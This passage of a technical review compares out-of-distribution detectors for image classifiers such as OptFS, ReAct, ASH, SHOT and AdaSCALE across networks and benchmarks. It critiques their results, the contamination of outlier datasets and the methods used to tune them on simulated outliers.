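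| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | MLP-Mixer-B | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.26% | 77.40% | 80.31% | 78.48% | 69.90% |
| Maximum logit | 80.92% | 72.60% | 82.99% | 77.82% | 66.28% |
| Energy score | 81.01% | 67.65% | 78.42% | 74.39% | 73.72% |
| ReAct | 86.54% | 76.86% | 77.18% | 81.32% | 69.24% |
| BFAct | 86.01% | 80.16% | 67.87% | 80.18% | 72.95% |
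| VRA | 88.58% | 35.66% | 18.73% | 38.21% | 85.39% |
| ASH-S | 90.25% | 18.52% | 33.91% | 38.29% | 84.07% |
| OptFS, maximum logit | 88.11% | 82.59% | 78.46% | 83.23% | 65.53% |
| OptFS, energy score | 88.56% | 82.66% | 75.94% | 83.00% | 67.64% |

OptFS has the best averages, but on most individual networks another detector does better. ASH-S performs best on ResNet-50, the network for which its designers chose its settings. BFAct has the highest AUROC on the two Swin transformers, 85.57% and 84.36%. OptFS has the highest AUROC only on the two original vision transformers.

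OptFS stands out because it never fails badly. Its lowest AUROC on any network is 78.46% with the maximum logit. ASH-S scores 18.52% on ViT-B-16, far below chance, because negative features make its scaling factor unreliable. VRA also fails on the networks where ASH-S does.

The advantage over ReAct is smaller but fairly consistent. OptFS with the maximum logit has a higher AUROC on seven of the eight networks, with an average lead of 1.9 points. The exception is Swin-S, where ReAct leads by 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each network, so the smallest differences could change with a different training run.

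The closest method to OptFS by FPR95 is the maximum logit without shaping, at 66.28% compared with 65.53% for OptFS. OptFS has the lower FPR95 of the two on only three of the eight networks: ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Swin-B. On ViT-B-16, shaping raised the AUROC of the maximum logit by ten points but left its FPR95 almost unchanged, at 69.3%.

OptFS's lead on ViT-B-16 also depends heavily on two of the outlier datasets. OptFS beats the maximum softmax probability by 5.2 points of AUROC on average, but about three quarters of this comes from MNIST and ImageNet-O. On the other six datasets, the average lead is 1.8 points, and on Species the maximum softmax probability is ahead by 3.4.

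On the MLP-Mixers, OptFS does worse than no shaping. On MLP-Mixer-B, the plain maximum logit has the highest AUROC of all the detectors and beats OptFS on all eight outlier datasets. On MLP-Mixer-L, the plain maximum logit scores 81.86% and OptFS scores 78.85%. ASH-B has the highest AUROC there, 83.15%, but scores only 21.73% on MLP-Mixer-B.

Zhao and colleagues do not explain the poor results on MLP-Mixers. On MLP-Mixer-L, OptFS did better than the energy score by FPR95 and was roughly level with it by AUROC, so the comparison also depends on which unshaped score is the baseline. Using the energy score instead of the maximum logit within OptFS improved its results slightly on ResNet-50 but raised its FPR95 on MLP-Mixer-B from 76.6% to 83.5%. Someone without outliers would have no data for choosing between the two scores.

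### Known classes among the outliers

The averages give equal weight to eight outlier datasets of very different quality. In their inspection, Bitterwolf and colleagues found the following shares of images that show an ImageNet class:

| Outlier dataset | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
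| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from categories that overlap with an ImageNet class. Places has a category for hayfields, for example, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Others contain a known object by chance, like the zebras among the pictures of striped textures.

These images can reverse the meaning of a good result. If a detector treated the known objects in Places like any other ID input, it would accept about 95% of those images, and its FPR95 could not be below about 57%. On ResNet-50, OptFS has an FPR95 of 46.0% on Places, ReAct 33.4% and BFAct 30.2%. These detectors must be flagging many pictures of known classes, and the benchmark rewards them for it. (This assumes that both papers used the same selection from Places, which is likely because it is the standard one.)

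The errors can also hide the strengths of a better detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a picture of a flying fox, an unknown animal, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the picture, which counts as a failure. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector flagged the picture, which counts as a success. When the researchers removed such images from four datasets, the Mahalanobis distance improved more than the maximum softmax probability on each.

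The two cleanest datasets offer a simple check on the comparison. These are the average AUROC figures for iNaturalist and OpenImage-O:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 | MLP-Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.7% | 86.5% | 84.7% |
| Maximum logit | 90.2% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| ReAct | 93.5% | 85.1% | 79.9% |
| ASH-S | 95.3% | 10.4% | 34.7% |
| OptFS, maximum logit | 94.6% | 89.0% | 81.4% |

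OptFS again comes close to ASH-S on the convolutional network, does best on the transformer, and is worse than the unshaped maximum logit on the MLP-Mixer. Mislabelled outliers therefore do not explain the main findings, but they do make small differences between averages hard to interpret.

### Smaller datasets

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues used a DenseNet-101 (a convolutional network), a ViT-B-16 fine-tuned on the dataset, and a very small MLP-Mixer trained from scratch. They again used eight outlier datasets, including house numbers, textures, scenes and whichever CIFAR dataset was not in-distribution. The table gives averages over the three networks.

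| Detector | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.38% | 89.96% | 75.20% | 77.69% |
| Maximum logit | 36.41% | 91.21% | 68.48% | 81.11% |
| Energy score | 36.02% | 91.19% | 67.54% | 81.45% |
| ReAct | 52.89% | 85.20% | 69.75% | 81.00% |
| ASH-S | 48.81% | 84.50% | 67.41% | 76.18% |
| OptFS, maximum logit | 40.17% | 88.30% | 68.53% | 81.22% |
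| OptFS, energy score | 41.85% | 87.70% | 66.07% | 81.95% |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score alone does better than either version of OptFS. On CIFAR-100, OptFS with the energy score has the highest AUROC, by only half a point. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that feature shaping seems ineffective on these smaller datasets, and claim only that OptFS does better on average than the other shaping rules.

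Dataset size may not be the main reason, because the drop on CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the small MLP-Mixer, where shaping lowered the energy score's AUROC from 82.8% to 71.8%. Shaping raised the AUROC from 93.5% to 94.1% on the DenseNet-101 and changed it by less than 0.1 points on the transformer. Together with the ImageNet results, this suggests that OptFS works poorly on MLP-Mixers, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered the small MLP-Mixer's AUROC by less than a point.

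### Transferred settings

The comparison gives OptFS an advantage because it was the only shaping rule the authors refitted to each network. Rules originally tuned for a ResNet-50 kept those settings on networks whose features have a different scale and can be negative. The results therefore reflect both how good each shape is and how well old settings transfer.

For ResNet-50 itself, the comparison looks sound. On the four outlier datasets that the original ReAct and ASH papers used, Zhao and colleagues got an FPR95 of 30.7% for ReAct and about 23% for ASH-B and ASH-S, close to the published figures of 31.4% and about 23%. With the maximum logit, OptFS averages 31.5% on the same datasets, so it performs about as well as ReAct and worse than ASH.

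The results for CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile with earlier work. On DenseNet-101, Zhao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 82.0% and an AUROC of 76.5% for ReAct. Sun and Li's *DICE* (2021), which introduces a detector that keeps only each class's most important weights, reports 26.5% and 95.0% for ReAct on the same kind of network. For CIFAR-100, the two papers' AUROC figures for ReAct are 78.3% and 84.5%, respectively.

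The gap on CIFAR-10 may be due to a limit c that was too low for this network's features, since clipping at too low a percentile also did more harm than good on ImageNet. The two papers may also have used different outlier datasets, but this is less plausible as a cause and unlikely to explain the whole gap. The outliers used by Zhao and colleagues were not especially hard to detect, because the plain energy score had an FPR95 of only 31.7% on them.

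The difference is large enough to affect the ranking. With the AUROC figures from *DICE* in the averages, ReAct reaches 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and 83.1% on CIFAR-100, ahead of OptFS on both. This calculation is rough because it mixes results from two papers, but it shows that the claim that OptFS beats all other shaping rules on CIFAR may depend on how well ReAct was set up.

A user without outliers could realistically use settings borrowed from another network instead of OptFS, but the failures of ASH-S and VRA on transformers show that this can be risky. Another option is to set ReAct's limit at a percentile of the new network's own features. ReAct's designers chose that percentile with noise images, which anyone can generate. Zhao and colleagues fitted their own multipliers to noise images on all eight ImageNet networks but did not retune the competing rules this way. Their experiments show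 that OptFS is safer than borrowed settings, but not that its shape is better than a simpler one tuned for the same network without real outliers.

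## Tuning detectors on outliers simulated from training data

Someone who prefers ReAct or another detector with tunable settings to OptFS can tune it on simulated outliers instead of collecting real ones. These can be random images, altered training images, or images from training classes that are left out when the network is retrained. Settings that work on simulated outliers may not suit real ones.

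### Noise images

Mondal and colleagues generated noise images by drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and clipping it to the range from 0 to 255. They tried standard deviations of 32, 64 and 128. At 32 almost no values need clipping and the image is a muted speckle, while at 128 about a third of the values fall outside the range and become 0 or 255.

*VRA* tested 120 combinations of its method's three settings on noise images. The combination it chose gave an average FPR95 of 23.3% on ResNet-50, compared with 31.4% for ReAct. Mondal and colleagues got worse results when they tuned VRA on noise. Its AUROC on iNaturalist was 92.3%, compared with 97.1% in the original paper.

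The search range may explain the difference. VRA sets features below a cutoff to zero and adds to intermediate ones. The VRA paper only considered cutoffs between the 50th and 70th percentiles and additions of up to 0.7, while Mondal and colleagues allowed cutoffs between the 10th and 80th percentiles and additions of up to 5. A narrow range limits the damage that unsuitable outliers can do, but choosing one requires knowing which values are sensible.

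### Adversarial images

Adversarial images start from ID images. The fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the network's error, and then moves every value by the same amount ε in the direction that increases it:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where L is the error on image x with correct label y. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.40, 0.70 and 0.20 and the gradients 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02. With ε = 0.01, the new values are 0.41, 0.69 and 0.21. Mondal and colleagues used 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1 for ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change is about one brightness level out of 255 and the largest about 25.

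Tuning uses these images because the change moves them to regions where ID images are rare. However, a slightly altered photograph of a tench still shows a tench, so it is not an outlier under OpenOOD's definition. A detector tuned on such images may learn to recognise the alteration without getting any better at recognising unknown fish.

Mondal and colleagues describe adversarial tuning as new to the literature on OOD detection, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already used it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, and its settings include a weight for each layer. They compared tuning on adversarial images with tuning on 1,000 real outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers. These are the AUROC figures for a ResNet-34:

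| ID dataset | Outliers | Tuned on real outliers | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 98.2% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 98.2% | 82.3% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that their method keeps its performance without real outliers. That is roughly true for CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the detector lost 10 to 16 points. The loss also depends on the network. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN fell by only 0.1 points.

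### Choosing the strength of the disturbance

Both kinds of image require choosing a strength. *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) tried values of ε from 0.01 to 5.0 and kept the one that did best on a separate portion of the adversarial images. Mondal and colleagues use a similar rule for noise and adversarial images. For each strength, they find the settings with the highest AUROC and test them on new artificial outliers of the same strength. They then keep the strength with the best result on the new outliers.

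The weakness of this rule is that it tests the settings for each noise strength on noise of that same strength. If the best settings for strong noise score 99.9% on strong noise, and the best settings for weak noise score 97% on weak noise, the rule would choose strong noise, but perhaps only because strong noise is easier to detect. The comparison doesn't show which settings would catch more unknown fish.

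One can also mix several kinds of artificial outlier. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) used two kinds of noise, averages of two ID images, and ID images cut into 16 patches and shuffled. In a study of medical images, Thiagarajan and co-authors found that it also matters whether the artificial examples are created as images or in the network's feature space.

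### Holding out training classes

SHOT, short for simulated hold-out tuning, uses real photographs as artificial outliers. Mondal and colleagues treat some of the training classes as unknown and retrain the network without them. For CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose M of the ten classes at random. With M = 3, these might be cats, ships and trucks.
2. Train a new network on the other seven classes, which have 35,000 training images.
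3. Make several tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the known and the held-out classes.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are ten networks with different random choices.
5. Search for the detector settings with the highest AUROC, averaged over all ten networks and their tuning sets.
6. Do all this for each M from 1 to 5, and choose the best M.
7. Use the settings for that M with the original network, which knows all ten classes.

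Step 5 maximises

A(φ, M) = (1/NS) Σ_i Σ_j AUROC(φ; f_i, T_ij),

where φ stands for the settings, f_i is the i-th of N networks, and T_ij is the j-th of its S tuning sets. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, as for PLF.

Averaging prevents a single choice of classes from deciding the result. When a network has been trained on dogs, cats are hard to recognise as unknown because the two look alike, while ships are easier if the network was trained on no other vehicles. Suppose that clipping at the 80th percentile gives AUROCs of 92%, 75% and 89% on three networks, and clipping at the 90th gives 88%, 84% and 90%. The 80th percentile does better on the first network, but the 90th has the higher average, 87.3% compared with 85.3%.

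Like the calibration photographs, the images of known classes in step 3 should be ones the network did not train on. The algorithm as written draws them from the training data, although a footnote suggests that the experiments used separate images.

Only the settings transfer to the original network, so the threshold still has to come from new ID images. Even the settings may not fit exactly. For example, ReAct's limit in these experiments is a feature value rather than a percentile, so it would be wrong for the original network if retraining on fewer classes changed the scale of the features.

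### Earlier uses of held-out classes

The idea is older than SHOT. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) recommends choosing a threshold by leaving out a different group of classes in each round of validation. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019), which is about identifying the camera that took a picture, is even closer to SHOT. In one of its strategies, the researchers trained on half of the camera models, chose the settings using the other half as unknowns, and then trained the final classifier on all of them.

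Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018) used held-out classes for training in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*. For CIFAR-100 they trained five networks, each learning to give uncertain predictions for a different group of 20 classes. They used real outliers from iSUN to choose settings and which version of each network to keep, so the method was not ID-only. SHOT adds averaging over random splits and a rule for choosing M, and applies the idea to post-hoc detectors.

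### Results against noise and adversarial tuning

Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors in each of the three ways. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (a 200-class version of ImageNet), and both ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2 for ImageNet-1K. The following AUROC figures average their results over OpenOOD's test outliers and then over these five combinations of dataset and network.

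| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned with SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ASH-B | 1 | 83.0% | 84.1% | 83.7% |
| KNN | 1 | 80.7% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| VRA | 3 | 78.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| PLF | 7 | 79.9% | 82.0% | 84.9% |

SHOT's advantage over noise is largest for the detectors with several settings, at 6.6 points for VRA and 5.0 for PLF. Its advantage over adversarial images is smaller, at 1.2 points for VRA and 2.9 for PLF, and ASH-B and KNN do no better with SHOT.

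In this comparison, the additional settings of VRA and PLF give them no advantage over ReAct, which has only one setting. With SHOT, they only match ReAct, and they lose much more performance when the tuning set is unsuitable.

The results also vary by kind of outlier, which the averages don't show. For ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, the table in Mondal and colleagues' paper shows that SHOT gave PLF its best results on three of the five outlier datasets (SSB-hard, NINCO and iNaturalist), although they write in the text that it did so on all five. On Textures, PLF scored 95.4% when tuned on noise and 90.3% with SHOT, and on OpenImage-O noise was ahead by 0.1 points. On SSB-hard, PLF scored 64.5% with noise and 73.8% with SHOT. This makes sense if noise resembles textures more than it resembles photographs of unfamiliar objects.

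### Results against tuning on real outliers

For ImageNet-1K and ResNet-50, the next table compares SHOT with tuning on the outliers that OpenOOD supplies. All figures are AUROC.

| Detector | Near-OOD, OpenOOD's outliers | Near-OOD, SHOT | Far-OOD, OpenOOD's outliers | Far-OOD, SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.38% | 77.44% | 93.67% | 92.64% |
| ASH-B | 78.17% | 78.22% | 95.74% | 95.26% |
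| KNN | 71.10% | 71.48% | 90.18% | 89.93% |
| VRA | 77.75% | 75.29% | 94.89% | 91.85% |
| PLF | 76.82% | 78.08% | 95.27% | 91.90% |

The scores of the three detectors with one setting change little, except that ReAct loses one point on far-OOD images. PLF gains 1.3 points on near-OOD images but loses 3.4 on far-OOD images, and VRA loses on both. Mondal and colleagues describe the results as comparable, "without an appreciable performance loss". That description fits the simpler detectors better than VRA and PLF. Each ImageNet-1K figure comes from a single trained network, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

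SHOT had lower far-OOD results for all five detectors, and also on ImageNet-200. Mondal and colleagues had expected that a detector tuned on held-out classes, which lie close to the ID data, would also catch outliers that lie further away. Such a detector catches most of them, but tuning on other outliers works better. Some of OpenOOD's tuning and test outliers come from the same source, which may explain part of this difference.

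The energy score without shaping is a strong baseline on CIFAR-10, scoring 87.6% on near-OOD and 91.2% on far-OOD images in OpenOOD's own results. Tuned with SHOT, ReAct scored 87.5% and 91.0%, and PLF 86.8% and 90.6%. ASH-B scored only 78.0% and 80.7%, even after SHOT had improved it. No value of ASH-B's setting leaves the features unchanged, so tuning cannot reduce it to the plain energy score. SHOT's simulated outliers could also help decide whether to use a shaping rule at all, but Mondal and colleagues use them only to choose each detector's settings.

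They did not test OptFS either. A rough comparison is possible for ResNet-50 using the results that Zhao and colleagues report for OptFS with the maximum logit:

| Detector | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptFS | 96.6% | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| ReAct, SHOT | 94.9% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| ASH-B, SHOT | 96.6% | 96.3% | 92.9% |
| VRA, SHOT | 92.2% | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| PLF, SHOT | 94.4% | 90.3% | 91.0% |

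The two papers may have used different trained weights and sets of images. Even so, OptFS does at least as well here as most rules tuned with SHOT, and it doesn't require retraining any networks.

### How many classes to hold out

The held-out classes cover few kinds of outlier if M is too small, and the retrained networks differ too much from the original if it is too large. Mondal and colleagues choose M the way they choose the noise level, by comparing results on newly drawn tuning sets. The printed formula maximises a loss, presumably a slip for maximising AUROC. Choosing M this way has the same weakness as choosing the noise level, because each M comes with different simulated outliers.

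For ImageNet-200, they tried holding out 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes. For ASH-B and PLF, they report the results for 10 classes, but their tables show that this option gave both detectors their lowest average AUROC on real outliers. Holding out 30 classes would have raised ASH-B from 88.4% to 89.3% and PLF from 87.1% to 88.0%.

On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, M made almost no difference to ASH-B, but PLF's average ranged from 85.1% to 87.3%. PLF did best with 50 classes held out, the smallest number tested.

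### Do held-out classes resemble future outliers?

Held-out classes come from the same collection as the known ones, so the two differ mainly in what the pictures show. In the river survey, held-out species are therefore a reasonable model of an unknown species. If the classifier knows 30 species, its owner can retrain it on 25 and tune the detector on the other five, which were photographed by the same cameras in the same water. But the held-out species would not represent a boot or a plastic bag. With only three classes, as in the earlier example, there would be three ways to hold one out, and each would leave a classifier with two classes.

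Pre-training can also make simulated outliers too easy to detect. Many people start from a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to their own classes. ImageNet includes tench, so the network already has features for tench, even if its owner leaves that species out of the retraining. Tench would then be an easier outlier than a species absent from all of the network's training data. A strict simulation would also have to leave the species out of the pre-training, which is rarely practical.

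### Cost and kinds of network

The experiments required 50 retrained networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each of the two network types on ImageNet-1K. Mondal and colleagues report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation. That figure cannot include training a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, which takes far longer on such a machine. They acknowledge that the method could require a lot of computation for transformers, large language models and tasks such as segmentation, where a network labels every pixel.

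A user who has already chosen M needs fewer networks, and can use the same ones to tune several detectors. But someone who downloads a trained classifier without its training data cannot use SHOT. OptFS also needs ID images, but not their labels.

All the networks in the study are convolutional. ASH and VRA failed badly on vision transformers with settings carried over from a ResNet-50, and SHOT might find better settings. This seems plausible for VRA, since a misplaced cutoff may be part of the problem. ASH-B has only one setting to adjust, and its scaling can break down on negative features even after tuning.

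### Identifying radio transmitters

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), two of SHOT's designers, applied it to radio signals in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*. Small imperfections in a transmitter's hardware leave traces in its signal that a classifier can use to identify the device. A security system also has to detect signals from unknown devices.

The data are recordings of four base stations in Salt Lake City, made on two days and cut into slices of 512 samples. The classifier, a ResNet-18 adapted to signals, learned to recognise three of the stations, with each station on each day as a separate class. Recordings of the fourth station were the outliers. For SHOT, the researchers held out two of the six classes at a time and trained six networks.

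They compared SHOT with tuning on real outliers in three scenarios. In the first two, the real outliers were the fourth station's signals from one of two days, and the test used its signals from the other. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Tested on day 2, tuned on day 1 | Tested on day 2, SHOT | Tested on day 1, tuned on day 2 | Tested on day 1, SHOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 53.4% | 49.7% | 87.6% | 93.1% |
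| VRA | 70.6% | 69.6% | 86.6% | 95.0% |
| PLF | 75.7% | 75.8% | 45.0% | 93.2% |

PLF scored below chance when it was tuned on signals from the same transmitter as the test but a different day, while SHOT gave 93.2% on the same test. Neither kind of tuning worked well on day 2. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the features of the day 2 signals overlap with those of the known stations, in which case better settings would help little.

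In the third scenario, they tuned on a random 0.1% to 30% of the outliers from both days and tested on the rest. SHOT used none of these outliers and reached 85.8% with ReAct, 90.7% with VRA and 90.2% with PLF. About five sixths of the fourth station's signals come from day 1, so these averages mostly reflect the easier day. If both days counted equally, the figures would be about 71%, 82% and 85%.

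Mondal and Sundaramoorthi call SHOT comparable to tuning on up to 30% of the real outliers. The gap between the two is under two points for ReAct. For PLF, tuning on 30% of the real outliers was noticeably better, with an AUROC of 93.5% and an FPR95 of 25.0%, compared with 90.2% and 32.6% for SHOT.

The gain also required few outliers. With 0.1% of them (about 62 slices), PLF scored 89.6%, slightly below SHOT. With 1% (about 620 slices), it scored 91.8%, above SHOT. A small sample of outliers can therefore be more useful than simulated ones if it comes from the same conditions as the outliers in use, but tuning can fail otherwise, as it did for PLF on day 2.

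In this study, SHOT's simulated outliers often came from transmitters the network had also trained on, recorded under different conditions. Of the 15 ways to hold out two of the six classes, only three remove a station completely. In the other 12, the training data still include both held-out stations from their other day, and at least half of the six splits must be of this kind. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi want detectors to flag changes in conditions too, but tuning a system that only has to recognise unknown devices would require holding out whole stations.

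The evidence comes from one unknown station. The only other method without real outliers was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and treats badly reproduced signals as outliers. It scored only 46.7%, so beating it is weak evidence. The study includes no results for noise tuning or for the energy score without shaping, so we can't tell how much of the performance is due to SHOT.

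## Independent comparisons across architectures, training methods and datasets

Two later papers test OptFS on further networks, but each also proposes its own detector. *AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) uses eight ImageNet networks and seven outlier datasets, and *CADRef* (Ling, Chang and colleagues) uses seven networks and six outlier datasets. Both papers take their ImageNet networks pretrained from the PyTorch library.

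Researchers who propose a detector have an incentive to set it up more carefully than its rivals, so the margins by which the new detectors win may be inflated. The ranking of the older detectors is more trustworthy, since neither research team had a stake in it.

### Results by network

Regmi's AUROC figures for OptFS and SCALE appear below, next to the best of the three basic scores for each network, which can only be picked in hindsight. The near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O, and the far-OOD datasets are iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Textures and Places.

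| Network | Near-OOD, best basic score | Near-OOD, SCALE | Near-OOD, OptFS | Far-OOD, best basic score | Far-OOD, SCALE | Far-OOD, OptFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 74.2% | 71.0% | 88.2% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 71.5% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 88.3% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 71.6% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| DenseNet-201 | 68.9% | 73.7% | 72.1% | 87.4% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
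| RegNet-Y-16 | 84.8% | 82.9% | 75.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 80.8% | 60.1% | 75.3% | 87.9% | 62.6% | 83.6% |
| ViT-B-16 | 68.6% | 56.2% | 72.7% | 84.6% | 72.3% | 87.4% |
| Swin-B | 69.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% | 82.0% | 66.8% | 87.8% |

Regmi says OptFS generalises best among the earlier detectors, and the average FPR95 results support this. On far-OOD images, OptFS averaged 38.3% and the next best, BFAct, 42.1%. The lead was smaller on near-OOD images, at 71.9% against 73.8%, and a variant of SCALE that rescales the logits matched OptFS on AUROC.

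Regmi also writes that OptFS excels on EfficientNet, ViT-B-16 and Swin-B, while scaling rules do as well or better on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, RegNet and DenseNet. This is correct when shaping rules are compared only with each other. On EfficientNetV2-L, however, the maximum softmax probability had a higher AUROC than OptFS by 5.5 points on near-OOD images and 4.3 on far-OOD images. On RegNet-Y-16, OptFS lowered the AUROC of the energy score by 9.6 and 7.1 points, respectively.

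Ling and colleagues included two strong detectors that do not shape features. GEN computes a kind of entropy from the highest class probabilities. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the main directions of the training features. These are their AUROC figures, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures, OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O:

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | GEN | ViM | ASH-S | OptFS | CADRef |
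|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| RegNetX-8GF | 78.3% | 83.4% | 88.1% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.8% | 82.4% | 81.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 76.2% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 20.3% | 85.1% | 87.5% |
| ViT-B-16 | 79.3% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 18.1% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| Swin-B | 77.8% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 19.2% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
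| MaxViT-T | 80.4% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 55.3% | 75.1% | 87.7% |
| Average | 77.7% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 54.3% | 84.9% | 88.2% |

The two tables show the same main pattern that Zhao and colleagues found. Scaling rules do very well on ResNets but fail on some other networks, while OptFS is slightly worse on ResNets but does not fail on the others. The failures are not limited to transformers, since ASH-S fails on ConvNeXt-B and SCALE fails on EfficientNetV2-L, and both networks are convolutional.

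In every study, OptFS also did worse than an unshaped score on at least one network: the MLP-Mixers in the original paper, RegNet-Y-16 and EfficientNetV2-L in Regmi's, and MaxViT-T in Ling and colleagues'. Someone without outliers would find it hard to predict whether OptFS will do worse on their network. The network's family is not a reliable guide, since OptFS beat the energy score by almost eight points on RegNetX-8GF but clearly lost on RegNet-Y-16.

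Comparing OptFS only with other shaping rules also overstates how well it works on transformers. On ViT-B-16, ViM had an FPR95 of 49.4%, compared with 66.0% for OptFS. GEN's FPR95 was 6 to 20 points lower than OptFS's on ConvNeXt-B and all three transformers.

### Near-OOD results depend on ImageNet-O

To OpenOOD's two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet, Regmi added ImageNet-O, the collection of images chosen to fool a ResNet-50. Averaging the AUROC figures over the eight networks for each dataset separately shows how much this matters:

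| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 73.0% | 81.6% | 56.4% |
| Maximum logit | 72.7% | 80.8% | 59.8% |
| ReAct | 71.1% | 79.5% | 66.9% |
| OptFS | 70.1% | 80.5% | 71.1% |

OptFS beats the maximum softmax probability on near-OOD data only because of ImageNet-O. On the other two datasets combined, the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC 2.0 points higher and a lower FPR95 (68.9% compared with 70.8%). On SSB-hard, it has the higher AUROC on seven of the eight networks.

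This fits the algebra, in which dropping the outlier term does the most harm when outliers score almost as high as ID inputs. Regmi gives a related explanation, that reshaping a near-OOD input's features can distort informative logits when those features closely resemble an ID image's.

This result is discouraging for the river survey, because an unknown fish resembles an image from SSB-hard or NINCO more than it resembles a texture. The gains on ImageNet-O would help mainly with fish that the classifier confidently mislabels.

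### Known objects among the outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO, short for "no ImageNet class objects", in response to the known objects they had found in the usual outlier datasets. This contamination affects the following results:

- The original ReAct and ASH experiments on ImageNet averaged over four datasets that include Places and Textures.
- Zhao and colleagues' average over eight datasets also includes Species and ImageNet-O.
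- Regmi's near-OOD average includes ImageNet-O, and the far-OOD average includes Places and Textures.
- Three of Ling and colleagues' six datasets are Places, Textures and ImageNet-O.

The best far-OOD results are now too good to take at face value. On ResNet-50, Regmi reports an FPR95 averaged over four far-OOD datasets of 21.4% for SCALE and 17.8% for AdaSCALE. But these datasets, like Places, contain known objects. If a detector accepts 95% of those objects, its average FPR95 must be at least about 22%, even if it rejects every true outlier.

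If the dataset versions match, these detectors must be flagging many images of known classes, so a further drop in this average would be hard to interpret as better detection. OptFS's 25.7% is just above the limit, so part of its deficit on this network may not be a real weakness.

NINCO was built to avoid the problem, so it is the safest of these datasets for comparing detectors. AdaSCALE still leads on NINCO, averaging 86.2% over the eight networks, compared with 80.5% for OptFS.

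### AdaSCALE's gains and its use of outliers

In SCALE, a fixed percentile p determines which features count towards s₂ in the factor exp(s₁/s₂). AdaSCALE lets p depend on the input. The idea is that a small disturbance of the image shifts the largest features more for outliers than for ID images. The detector works as follows:

1. Change the 5% of pixel values that have the least influence on the predicted class, and run the network again.
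2. Add up how much the top 1% of the features have shifted, and call this Q.
3. Compute Q′ = 10Q + C, where C is the sum of the top 5% of features in the disturbed image.
4. Find F, the share of ID validation images whose Q′ is no higher.
5. Set p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min), and apply SCALE with this percentile.

C tends to be higher for ID images, so it counteracts Q. Regmi includes it because Q alone sometimes produces scaling factors so extreme that the logits have little effect.

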